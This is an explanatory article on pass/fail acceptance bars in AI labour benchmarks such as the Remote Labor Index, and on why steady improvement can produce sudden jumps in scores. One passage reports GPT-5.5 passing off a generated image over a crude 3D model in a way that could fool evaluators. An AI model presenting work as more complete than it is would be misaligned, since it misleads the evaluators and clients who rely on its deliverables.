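# Pass/Fail Acceptance Scores and Apparent Jumps in AI Automation

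## Background: capability, scores and pass marks

Some tests of artificial intelligence (AI) count a task as done only if a client or an employer would accept the result as delivered. Scores on such tests can stay near zero for a long time and then climb very fast, and working out what, if anything, changed when the climb began takes some care. A school exam with a pass mark has the same structure and is easier to understand.

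Two students at different schools sit the same exam at the end of every term, with a pass mark of 60 out of 100. Both score 30 on the first exam and gain 6 marks each term, so they reach 60 on the sixth. One school reports the marks, and the other reports only pass or fail. The first family sees the marks rise slowly and can work out after the third exam that the pass should come at the sixth. The second family sees five fails and then a pass, and might think something remarkable happened in the sixth term, although the student gained only the usual 6 marks.

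Both families leave out information. A pass/fail result doesn't distinguish a 54 from a 30 or, above the pass mark, a 60 from a 95. Marks alone don't show what a candidate is allowed to do. If the exam licenses electricians, neither a candidate with 54 nor one with 30 may wire houses for a living, but their marks don't show that. A total also doesn't show how a candidate reached it, which an employer would want to know. One candidate might get 54 by getting a little over half of every question right, and another by answering a little over half of the questions perfectly and leaving the rest blank.

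### Benchmarks, metrics and what they stand for

AI researchers call an exam of this sort a benchmark. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, describe a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric, which a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. The dataset holds the tasks, such as photographs to label or faulty programs to repair. The metric reduces a system's performance to one number by marking each output and then summarising the marks over the whole dataset. The marking step can determine the result. Suppose a system writes ten reports and each deserves 70 marks out of 100. A metric that averages the marks gives 70%, while one that measures the share of reports worth 75 or more gives 0%.

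Benchmarks began as a way to help people buy computers. Raji and colleagues trace the practice to the Standard EDP Reports of 1962, which compared machines from different vendors on prototype tasks. By 1976 the US government was running mock programs as part of its procurement. In the mid-1980s Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the American defence research agency, helped bring a similar approach to speech recognition and machine translation. Competitors had public training data and all attempted the same task, and a referee scored them. Because those tasks were narrow and practical, a program that scored well at transcribing speech could more or less transcribe speech.

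Researchers came to treat later benchmarks as tests of general abilities, using ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, to measure visual recognition and GLUE, a set of language exercises, to measure language understanding. Raji and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can support such broad claims. They also cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that many researchers had competed to build the best classifier of irises or mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology.

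Wagstaff's complaint rests on the difference between a score and a capability. A capability is what a system can do across all the situations somebody cares about, including those not on the test. Nobody can observe a capability directly, so *ECBD* (2024), a framework for designing language benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a way of gathering evidence about one. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales, which measure things that have a definite metric. Social scientists, who have faced this problem for much longer, use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

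In practice, people infer capability from scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the typical case, in which a system does well on a mathematics benchmark and researchers credit it with a general ability to reason mathematically. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who objected that a lawyer's job is not "to answer bar exam questions all day". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, uses the phrase "evaluation gap" for the difference between test scores and usefulness in real settings. It attributes the gap to outdated tests, tests with narrow tasks, and contamination, where test questions have leaked into the system's training data.

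*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined how similarly 56 benchmarks rank the same AI models. If reasoning tests and knowledge tests measure different things, two reasoning tests should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge test. But across capability benchmarks, rankings correlated as strongly between subjects as within them. This may be because a better model is simply better at most things. That doesn't explain why, in some cases, benchmarks with a common score format or task structure agreed more closely than benchmarks with a common subject. The way a test is scored can affect how it ranks models, whatever its subject.

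### Language models and agents

Most of the systems discussed here are built on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. It works in tokens, which are short chunks of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word splits into several. Companies sell access to their models by the token. *Claude Fable 5.2*, the AI company Anthropic's product page for its most capable generally available model for technical work, lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A job with 500,000 tokens of background documents and 100,000 tokens of output therefore costs $8, half for input and half for output.

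The model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights make up nearly all of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Whenever the model makes a wrong prediction during training, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the same mistake less likely. The first and most compute-intensive stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, often by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones.

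When researchers call one model larger than another, they may mean that it has more parameters, that it learned from more text, or that its training used more computation. The ambiguity matters little because developers have usually increased all three together. Until about the start of 2025, according to the same report, improvement came largely from making models larger and training them on more data with more computing power. Since then, more of the gains have come from post-training and from letting models use extra computation to write out intermediate steps before answering. The same model can now earn different scores depending on how much of this extra computation its operator allows.

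A language model on its own only produces text. To do a job, it needs ways to open files, run programs and check the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards a goal, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes along the way, and act on its surroundings (creating files, using websites, delegating to other agents) with little or no human oversight. The machinery added to the model to make this possible is called the agent scaffold or harness. *SIA* (2026) counts all of an agent's fixed code and text as scaffold, including the standing instructions at the top of every request and the code that passes the model's commands to its tools.

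*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports tests of agents on freelance work and shows how much a scaffold can contain. The testers start with the coding agents that software developers already use every day. They add a tool that lets the model take a screenshot, click or type, and take another screenshot to see the effect. They then run the agent on a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications for work such as three-dimensional modelling, video, audio and page layout. A score from such a test reflects both the model and the scaffold, so an improvement in either can raise it.

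### Helping a worker and replacing one

Suppose a homeowner needs a floor plan that would take an architect ten hours to draw, and an AI produces one in a few minutes with two walls in the wrong place. An architect given this draft might spend an hour finding the mistakes and two hours correcting them, saving seven hours. A homeowner without an architect cannot tell which walls are wrong, so the same draft is useless to him, and harmful if a builder follows it.

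The architect's case is an example of assistance, in which the AI speeds up a worker who still answers for the result. The homeowner's case is an attempt at replacement, in which the AI's output goes to the client in place of the worker's. Economists often call these augmentation and automation. The benefit of assistance can be measured in time saved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies in which software developers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20–30% faster. Time saved tends to grow as drafts improve, though checking a bad enough draft takes longer than working without one. Replacement brings no such gradual gain, because the client can do without the worker only when no necessary step still needs one.

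A test can therefore give useful evidence about whether AI can assist workers but almost none about whether it can replace them. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) argues that good results on tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, indicate a large potential for augmentation but do not measure how far an AI can take a whole project from the client's brief to the finished product.

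### The acceptance bar

To measure replacement, testers use an acceptance bar, the quality level at which a client or employer would accept a piece of work as delivered, with no human repair. The pass rate is the share of tasks on which a system's output meets that bar. Testers word the standard differently. The Center for AI Safety speaks of "a quality a paying client would actually accept", and Mazeika and colleagues have their judges consider what a "reasonable client" would do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, took tasks from her workplace, the research institute Epoch AI, and judged the results by its "employee standard". A freelancer's client and a permanent employer may well set different bars.

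Pass/fail scores appeal to economists because clients pay for finished work, and nobody pays 54% of the fee for a floor plan that is 54% right. Adding up what clients paid professionals for the projects an AI completed to an acceptable standard gives the value of the work it could have taken over. An average mark can't be converted into money this way. Pass/fail scores also make different trades comparable, since a client can accept or refuse an advertising jingle, a spreadsheet or an engagement ring, though no sensible marking scheme covers all three.

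Forecasters also like pass marks because they lead to clear questions that can later be answered. A finance ministry or a trade union can easily understand the question of what share of freelance projects an AI could deliver by 2028, and it will have an answer in 2028. An average checklist score has neither advantage. When the test consists of real jobs, the worry about lawyers and bar exams is also smaller, because the exam and the work are nearly the same. Some of the worry remains because the client in a benchmark is usually imaginary. An evaluator estimates what a client would do, and no money changes hands.

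Pass/fail scoring counts work that falls just short of the acceptance bar the same as hopeless work. The Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, uses this kind of scoring. Its best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026, a figure Anthropic reports for Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone drawing conclusions about jobs from such a rise has to address three questions.

A pass/fail score can jump suddenly whether the system improved gradually or all at once. A student who gains 6 marks every term and a student who struggles for five terms and then suddenly understands algebra can both get five fails and then a pass. Since 2022, researchers have debated whether similar jumps in language models are in the score or in the system. The debate is about "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones and not predictable by extrapolating from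 the smaller ones.

If clients routinely accept work that scores 54 and fix it themselves, then the pass mark of 60 is just a marking convention, and little changes when a system crosses it. For the electrician, though, the pass mark determines whether there is any income at all. Paid work probably includes many cases of both kinds.

Marks from five failed exams give a trend for forecasting when a student will pass, provided that someone kept the marks, the student keeps improving at the same rate, and the examiners don't change the pass mark. A record of only the five fails gives nothing to extrapolate.

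## How an acceptance bar becomes an automation rate

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI systems, created the Remote Labor Index (RLI) together. Its main score is the automation rate, the share of projects on which human evaluators judge an AI's work at least as good as the original professional's. The testers had to decide which projects to include, how many resources to give the AI and how strictly to judge its work. Some of those decisions affected the score a good deal, and the testers changed several of them after the first results.

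### Choosing the projects

Mazeika and colleagues started from the 64 job categories on Upwork, an online marketplace for hiring freelancers. They removed physical work such as local photography, work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. That left 43 categories. They advertised for freelancers in each category and bought samples of their finished jobs, paying an average of $41 per sample. The 358 freelancers they recruited had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork. After filtering the samples several times and adding a few dozen projects from other sources, they had 240 projects in 23 categories.

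The professionals reported their own hours and prices. Projects took 28.9 hours on average, but the median was only 11.5 because a minority were very large. Prices were similarly skewed, with a median of $200, a mean of about $633 and a few projects above $10,000. The whole set cost $143,991.

Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would have revealed little about progress. This was a sensible choice for a test meant to track improvement over years, but it meant that the first automation rates understated how much freelance work AI could do at the time. If the testers had added 30 writing projects and the best agent had passed 20 of them, its score would have been 26 out of 270, or 9.6%, instead of 2.5%.

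### One project, from brief to verdict

Each project has a brief, a folder of input files and the professional's finished work. In one, a client wants a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone (a long oval with pointed ends) in place of the rectangular one. The input is a reference photograph with a table of specifications. The professional delivered a 3D model and realistic images of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

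The agent receives the brief, the input files, and a list of file formats the evaluators can open. In the original tests, it was also told not to ask questions. A human freelancer unsure how thick to make the band could ask the client, but the agent had to guess.

Three trained evaluators then independently compare the agent's files with the professional's, rate the agent's work on a three-point scale, and write a justification. A 1 means the work does not satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would refuse it. A 2 means it satisfies the brief as well and the client would accept it. A 3 means it is also better overall. The majority decides, and a 2 or a 3 counts as a pass. Evaluators spend an average of 11.4 minutes on a project and are asked to take no more than 20. They stop early if they find a flaw that makes the work unusable.

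Mazeika and colleagues first tried a checklist of requirements for each project, but dropped it because an agent could satisfy the checklist, especially in design work, and still produce something no professional would hand over. They use the professional's own work as the standard instead, so the bar varies from project to project. If the professional left out a minor component, evaluators do not penalise the agent for leaving it out too.

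In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety showed a ring made by Claude Fable 5, then the highest-scoring model on the index. It was much better than earlier models' rings, but the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded. The Center concluded that a client would not accept the ring as finished work, so the agent earned nothing for it.

Many of the earlier failures were much further from the bar. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the written justifications from roughly 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Some deliverables had more than one problem. One typical failure was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In another, a house looked different from one view to the next. The few passes came mostly from audio editing,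 logos and other image work, report writing and code for interactive charts.

### How reliable the verdicts are

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a deliverable passed. Agreement this high is easy to reach when nearly everything fails. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time. If they each passed 41% at random, they would agree only about 52% of the time, so 94.4% agreement would be far more impressive now than it was in 2025. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex and its flaws harder to spot.

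The testers also rechecked every pass, since there were so few. To look for good work that evaluators had wrongly failed, two of the researchers judged a random sample of 50 projects themselves and found none. With a sample of that size, the true share of wrongly failed work could still be as high as 5.8%, more than double the best score at the time. The check therefore rules out a large hidden success rate but can't distinguish 2.5% from, say, 5%.

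Wrong passes are a bigger worry as the work improves. For a bathroom redesign project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude, untextured 3D model. An evaluator who looked only at the picture might have passed the work. Catching the fake required opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry.

### Passes counted in money

The automation rate gives a $50 job and a $10,000 job the same weight, so Mazeika and colleagues also report two measures that account for price. "Dollars earned" is the total the professionals charged for the projects an agent passed. "Autoflation" is the percentage fall in the cost of completing all the projects when a buyer uses the cheapest acceptable method, human or AI, for each one.

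Suppose three projects are priced at $200, $600 and $1,000, and an AI passes only the first, at a cost of $5. The automation rate is 33% and the dollars earned are $200. The cost of all three projects falls from $1,800 to $1,605, so autoflation is about 11%.

In the first results, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720, or 1.2% of the money available, because the projects it passed were cheaper than average. Agents can also rank differently by pass rate than by earnings. xAI's Grok 4 passed five projects worth $858 in total, while OpenAI's GPT-5 passed four worth $1,180.

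### The record since October 2025

The table gives the scores that matter most for the trend. Scores up to July 2026 come from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the November scores, which come from Anthropic's comparisons at the launch of Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes the GPT models, and Manus is a commercial AI agent.

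| System | Published | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | before July 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

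The last column is calculated from the percentages. Mazeika and colleagues describe a private set of 230 projects for scoring and ten public examples, but the published scores correspond to whole numbers of projects only if the total is 240, so the scores evidently include the public examples. Companies could have trained on those ten, but even if that led an agent to pass all of them, its score would rise by only about four percentage points.

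Counting whole projects makes it easier to see which differences are too small to matter. The rise from Manus to Opus 4.6 came from four projects, and one project separates Opus 5.5 from GPT-6 Astra. Scale Labs gives no margin of error for the automation rate. If the 240 projects are treated as a random sample of similar work, the margin is about two percentage points either way at a rate of 2.5% and about six at 41.3%. The rise from Manus to Opus 4.6 could therefore have been partly luck, but Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 is far too large to be explained by luck.

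Fable 5's score has changed since it was first published. In July 2026, both the newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), explained that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, and that the score would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22. Both figures fit 35 passes, out of 218 and 240 projects respectively. The current score of 15.8% is 38 out of 240, so the testers most likely ran the missing 22 projects later and Fable 5 passed three of them. After the revision, Fable 5 was still well ahead of every other model then on the leaderboard.

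### What changed besides the model

Agents worked under very different conditions in October 2025 and July 2026. In the first round, most models ran either in Scale AI's scaffold for operating a desktop computer or in OpenHands, which works through typed commands. The testers limited spending to $30 per project, and desktop sessions ended after an hour by default. In July, the Center for AI Safety switched to the companies' own coding agents, Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex CLI for OpenAI's, and added a tool for operating graphical programs. Each project could now run for up to 24 hours, with a powerful graphics processor if the work needed one. The budget rose to $50 per project, and to $150 for Fable 5, which charged more per token and needed the larger budget to finish most projects.

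The larger budget alone would probably have made little difference. In the first round the agents spent $2.34 per project on average, and none reached the $30 limit. They stopped because they considered the work finished, even though some had produced an eight-second video or a corrupt file.

The July setup dealt with this by adding a second agent as a critic. The critic opens the first agent's files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, as a demanding client would. It then sends the work back for revision until it approves the result or the money runs out. According to the Center for AI Safety, this improved the results and allowed extra spending to produce better work. It would help a pass/fail score in particular because many rejected deliverables had missing parts or broken files, which a careful check before delivery can catch. Each deliverable repaired well enough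 to pass adds a whole project to the total.

It is unclear how much of the July rise came from these changes. The clearest evidence is from the first round, in which GPT-5 passed four projects with typed commands and two with the desktop scaffold, though a difference of two projects could easily be chance. Opus 4.6 appears on the leaderboard only with an older scaffold, Claude Cowork, so its 4.17% can't be compared directly with the 8.33% of Opus 4.8. Running Opus 4.6 again in the new setup would have been a better test.

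The comparison within July is cleaner because GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all had the critic, the desktop and the 24 hours. Those additions therefore cannot explain why Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but its tokens cost more, so it could not buy three times as many.

Hinchcliffe gives the November scores but not the scaffold, budget or judging arrangements behind them, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic's comparison used the July setup. Even an unchanged budget might have bought a different amount of work because, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model costs less per token than its predecessor, Fable 5.1. At the new model's price of $40 per million output tokens, $150 pays for up to 3.75 million output tokens, before input costs.

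An illustrator who wants to know whether a client could now get the same work from an AI needs only the score of the best available system. It doesn't matter to her whether the model or the scaffold improved. But someone estimating how fast the models themselves are improving can't use the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% without knowing how much of it came from the scaffold.

### Stricter and looser bars

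GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, also compares an AI's work with a professional's and counts both wins and ties, so its stated bar is close to the RLI's. Yet when the RLI appeared in October 2025 with a best score of 2.5%, Mazeika and colleagues described AI models as already near human parity on GDPval. Parity on a win-or-tie measure means a score of at least 50%, because two equally good workers would each win half of the comparisons that did not end in a tie.

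Most of the gap probably comes from differences between the tasks. GDPval tasks involve work that many professions share, such as writing, while the RLI consists of whole projects and excludes content writing. A short writing task has few places to go wrong, but an animated advertisement needs a script, drawings, movement and sound that fit together, and one bad part can make the whole advertisement unacceptable.

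The two kinds of test can also rank models differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Opus 5.5 still led Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval in which a judge assesses the deliverables, although Fable 5.2 scored almost twice as high on the RLI. He expects most users to notice little difference between the two in everyday work and recommends Fable 5.2 for long or difficult tasks. That fits the scores fairly well, because if both models handle a test's tasks comfortably, its scores are weak evidence of which one can finish a difficult project, and the ranking may depend on smaller matters such as style.

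Mowshowitz also argues that the RLI gain alone shows that Fable 5.2 can do things that were previously impossible. This seems right for the projects themselves, since no earlier system had delivered acceptable work on nearly as many. But that doesn't mean the model has acquired a new kind of ability, because some of the 48 additional projects may have been near misses for Opus 5.5.

Epoch AI's employee standard is the strictest bar of the three. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Evaluators judge the work by the standards they expect of human colleagues. In an earlier, smaller attempt, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. In November 2026 Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra,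 and none met the employee standard, although the leading models in October had satisfied about two-thirds of the checklist behind it.

An employee's work is harder to replace than a freelancer's in at least one respect. The brief and input files for an RLI project contain everything an agent needs, because the testers removed projects where they didn't. At Epoch, the agent has to gather the context itself. The people judging its work there also know exactly what they wanted, while an RLI evaluator has to imagine a client and reach a verdict within about 20 minutes.

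Judging by GDPval alone, AI was already about as good as professionals in 2025. RLI scores were almost zero at that point and then rose quickly during 2026, while even the best models were still failing Epoch's standard in November 2026. These tests differ in their tasks as well as their strictness, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the bar. The Center for AI Safety's experiment comes closer, because an automated judge and human evaluators assessed the same work. The automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, and the human evaluators passed 6.25%. Under the automated judge, GPT-5.5 would have appeared to reach in July a level that no model reached under human judges until November.

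The ring with the crude prongs illustrates this for a single project. A client who wanted a picture to show a future spouse might well have accepted Fable 5's version in July, but a jeweller who had to cast the ring in gold would have refused it and every later version until a model got the prongs right.

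## Why steady gains look flat and then abrupt under a pass mark

A single ring can go from refused to accepted only once, so its pass/fail record is a row of zeros followed by a row of ones, however gradually the prongs improved. A benchmark averages many such records, and the average may not jump so abruptly. Its shape depends on how much the quality of the work varies, how many things must go right within one task, how similar the tasks are in difficulty, and how many tasks the benchmark includes. Each of these factors can make steady progress look flat and then abrupt, and they can all act at once.

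### A bar cutting through a spread of quality

Suppose a system tries many tasks and its work deserves 35 marks out of 100 on average. If the marks follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10, about two-thirds of the pieces fall between 25 and 45. If the pass mark is 60, only 0.6% of them pass, because a piece has to be at least 25 marks above average.

The general formula is

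pass rate = Φ((m − b) / s)

where m is the average quality, b is the bar and s is the standard deviation, or spread. The expression in brackets is the distance from the bar to the average, counted in spreads. The function Φ turns that distance into a share of the bell curve: Φ(−2) is 2.3%, Φ(−1) is 15.9% and Φ(0) is 50%.

The table shows the pass rate when each new version of the system raises the average score by 5 points and the pass mark stays at 60.

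| Average quality | Pass rate, spread of 2 | Pass rate, spread of 10 | Pass rate, spread of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 15.9% |
| 40 | 0.0% | 2.3% | 21.2% |
| 45 | 0.0% | 6.7% | 27.4% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 15.9% | 34.5% |
| 55 | 0.6% | 30.9% | 42.1% |
| 60 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 65 | 99.4% | 69.1% | 57.9% |

With a spread of 10, each version gains half a spread. The first gain adds 1.7 percentage points to the pass rate and the last adds 19, although the system improved at the same speed throughout. At first only the thin upper tail of the bell curve reaches the pass mark, so raising the average by one mark lets very few extra pieces pass. Later the thick middle of the curve crosses. One extra mark adds about 0.2 percentage points when the average is 35 and about 4 when it is 60. Once the average is well above the pass mark, the gains shrink again, so the pass rate follows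 an S-shaped curve.

With a spread of 2, the system passes almost nothing for five versions, and two versions later it passes almost everything. With a spread of 25, it already passes 16% of tasks at the start and improves steadily, by five to eight percentage points per version. So a gain of 5 marks can look gradual or abrupt, depending on how large it is relative to the spread. A gain of about 1.7 spreads in average quality would produce the Remote Labor Index's rise from 2.5% to 41.3%, if the bar and the spread stayed the same.

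The bar may also vary between tasks, as it does on the Remote Labor Index, where each professional's own work sets the standard. If bars vary around 60 with a standard deviation of 10, independently of the system's quality, the gap between quality and bar has a standard deviation of about 14. A system with an average of 35 then passes about 4% of tasks instead of 0.6%, because some bars are low. Variation in the bar makes the pass rate start rising earlier and climb more gradually.

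Real marks may not follow a bell curve, but the argument barely depends on that assumption. Zhilin Zhao's survey of deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), explains that a benchmark reports the probability that an underlying score exceeds a threshold, and that this probability can change sharply even when the scores shift smoothly. Any distribution with one hump and thin tails gives some version of the S-shaped pass-rate curve. The distribution's exact shape matters most when pass rates are low, because the earliest passes come from the far end of the tail, where a small error in the assumed distribution can change the predicted pass rate several times over.

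### Chains of steps

The floor plan that an AI draws with two walls in the wrong place shows another way for a pass rate to lag. Suppose the plan has 20 walls and the AI places each one correctly 90% of the time. On average it gets 18 walls right. The plan is acceptable only if all 20 are right, and the chance of that is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 12%. In general, if a task has k necessary steps and each succeeds with probability p,

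pass rate = pᵏ

With 20 steps, a step success rate of 80% gives a pass rate of about 1%. At 90% the pass rate is 12%, at 95% it is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. As the share of walls in the right place rises from 80% to 99%, the share of usable plans goes from almost none to most. Raising p from 80% to 81% adds about 0.3 percentage points to the pass rate, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 15.

Longer tasks require even higher reliability at each step. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that an agent with a 99% success rate per step has a pass rate below one half at 69 steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to time. He found that results from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, fitted reasonably well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would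 need to do the task. Under that rule, doubling the length of a task squares the pass rate, so an agent that completes a one-day task half the time would complete a two-day task a quarter of the time.

The rise also comes later when an answer has more parts that must all be right. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, consider models whose error rate on each part falls as they grow. If doubling a model's scale halves that error rate, then by their formula a 20-part answer needs about 20 times the scale of a one-part answer to reach the same high pass rate. They also tested a panel of trained models on multi-part questions. The all-or-nothing score stayed near zero until a single model crossed the threshold, while a graded score rose smoothly.

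The formula pᵏ assumes that errors are independent, meaning that the chance of getting one step right is the same whatever happened on the others. It also assumes that no one repairs a mistake. Without independence, the same p can produce very different pass rates. For example, an AI might get 95% of walls right in plans with 20 walls each. If every plan contained exactly one misplaced wall, the pass rate would be zero. If the AI drew 95% of plans perfectly and got every wall wrong in the rest, the pass rate would be 95%. Independent errors would give 36%, and any pass rate between 0 and 95% is possible.

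In practice, errors probably bunch together. Suppose half the plans are simple and half are awkward, and the AI gets 99% of walls right on the simple ones and 91% on the awkward ones. The average is still 95%, but the pass rate is 48%, because the AI makes most of its mistakes on plans it was likely to fail anyway. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, finds a similar pattern in real runs, which tend to go either well or badly wrong. It treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption, not an established law.

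Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) compared the formula with agents' actual results in *APIFlow-Bench*. The agents did small jobs through web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a sensor reading, both singly and in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single jobs. If its errors were independent, it would pass about 35% of the chains of 20, but it passed 72.7%, roughly the rate expected for a chain of six independent steps. Across all 19 models, the formula predicted a pass rate of 41% and the actual rate was 74%, excluding two sets of chains that every model failed at most of the longer lengths.

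Part of that gap comes from the marking. The grader checked only the final job and the earlier jobs it depended on, so an agent could pass a chain without getting all 20 right. A client who inspects every wall is stricter. Wan and colleagues also think that a model that handles the early jobs in a particular setting tends to handle the later ones. They don't measure how much each explanation contributes, so the experiment shows that the simple formula can be badly wrong, but not how wrong correlated errors alone would make it.

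The same experiment shows that the models' scores differ more when they must succeed repeatedly. Each model attempted every task five times. The models scored between 85% and 92% when one success was enough, but between 42% and 86% when all five attempts had to succeed. A company that can throw away four bad drafts would see little difference between these models, while a company whose agent sends payments would see a large one.

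Self-correction also helps, because the agent no longer has to get every step right the first time. If it finds and fixes half of its own mistakes, its success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, and its pass rate on a 20-step task rises from 12% to 36%. The critic that the Center for AI Safety added to its July tests presumably helped in this way. Improvements in drafting and checking also multiply. An agent that improves from 80% to 90% on each step and also learns to fix half of its remaining errors goes from 1% to 36% on the 20-step task.

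Wang and colleagues give an illustrative model for longer tasks. At each step, an agent has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an unfixed error has a 5% chance of doing irreversible damage. An agent that can't recover from errors has about a 10% chance of avoiding irreversible failure for 100 steps, compared with about 60% for an agent that has a 25% chance of recovering at each step. Real agents may recover much less often. In 72% of the 95 failed runs they examined, evidence of the error appeared before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on it. But the sample includes only failures, so it would leave out most runs in which an agent fixed its mistake.

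An older argument applied the chain formula to the tokens in a model's text. If a language model got each token wrong 1% of the time, only 37% of 100-token passages would be free of errors, and almost no long document would be. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that models do write coherent documents of many pages, partly because later text can correct earlier text and partly because most of the risk comes from a small fraction of the tokens. The number of risky steps therefore matters more than the total number of steps. The same is probably true of a freelance project, where the wrong file format can ruin the job but a slightly odd shade of grey rarely does.

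### Tasks of similar difficulty

A steady rise in a system's ability can look sudden on a test if most of the tasks need about the same ability. By contrast, a test might have 240 tasks with difficulties spaced evenly on an ability scale from 0 to 100. A system that passes every task below its own ability would then score 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% as its ability rises from 40 to 80 in steps of 10.

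Another test might have 240 tasks, with 40 spaced evenly in difficulty and the other 200 between 60 and 70. The five versions of the same system would score 7%, 8%, 10%, 95% and 97%. The score jumps at the fourth version because it passes the 200 clustered tasks, which the third version fails. The system is the same on both tests, so the jump comes from the test's mix of difficulties, and a more varied set of tasks would remove it.

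Testers can create such clusters unintentionally. They often leave out tasks that current AI can already do, as the Remote Labor Index did with content writing, which removes early passes and flattens the start of the curve. Tasks can also share an obstacle. If 60 projects all require a sound 3D model, an agent that can't build one fails all 60, whatever else it does well. Once it learns to build one, it may pass many of them at the same time. The test then concentrates the gain into one jump, but the agent has also learned a new skill.

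A mixture of very easy and very hard tasks causes another kind of delay. Suppose 24 of the 240 tasks are so easy that every version passes them, and the other 216 are far too hard for the early versions. The score stays at 10% while the system steadily improves on the hard tasks, then climbs once it starts passing them. Zhilin Zhao recommends looking at groups of tasks separately for this reason.

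To find out whether a benchmark's tasks cluster in difficulty, researchers need to estimate how hard each task is. Counting the models that fail a task isn't enough, because that number also depends on how good the models are. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates every test-taker's ability and every question's difficulty together. The paper then compares the estimated difficulties with an even spread.

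Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used a similar method on results from 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems. METR records how long each task takes a human. They found that tasks taking a human 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose with length. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A system improving at a constant rate would get through the first range quickly and the second more slowly.

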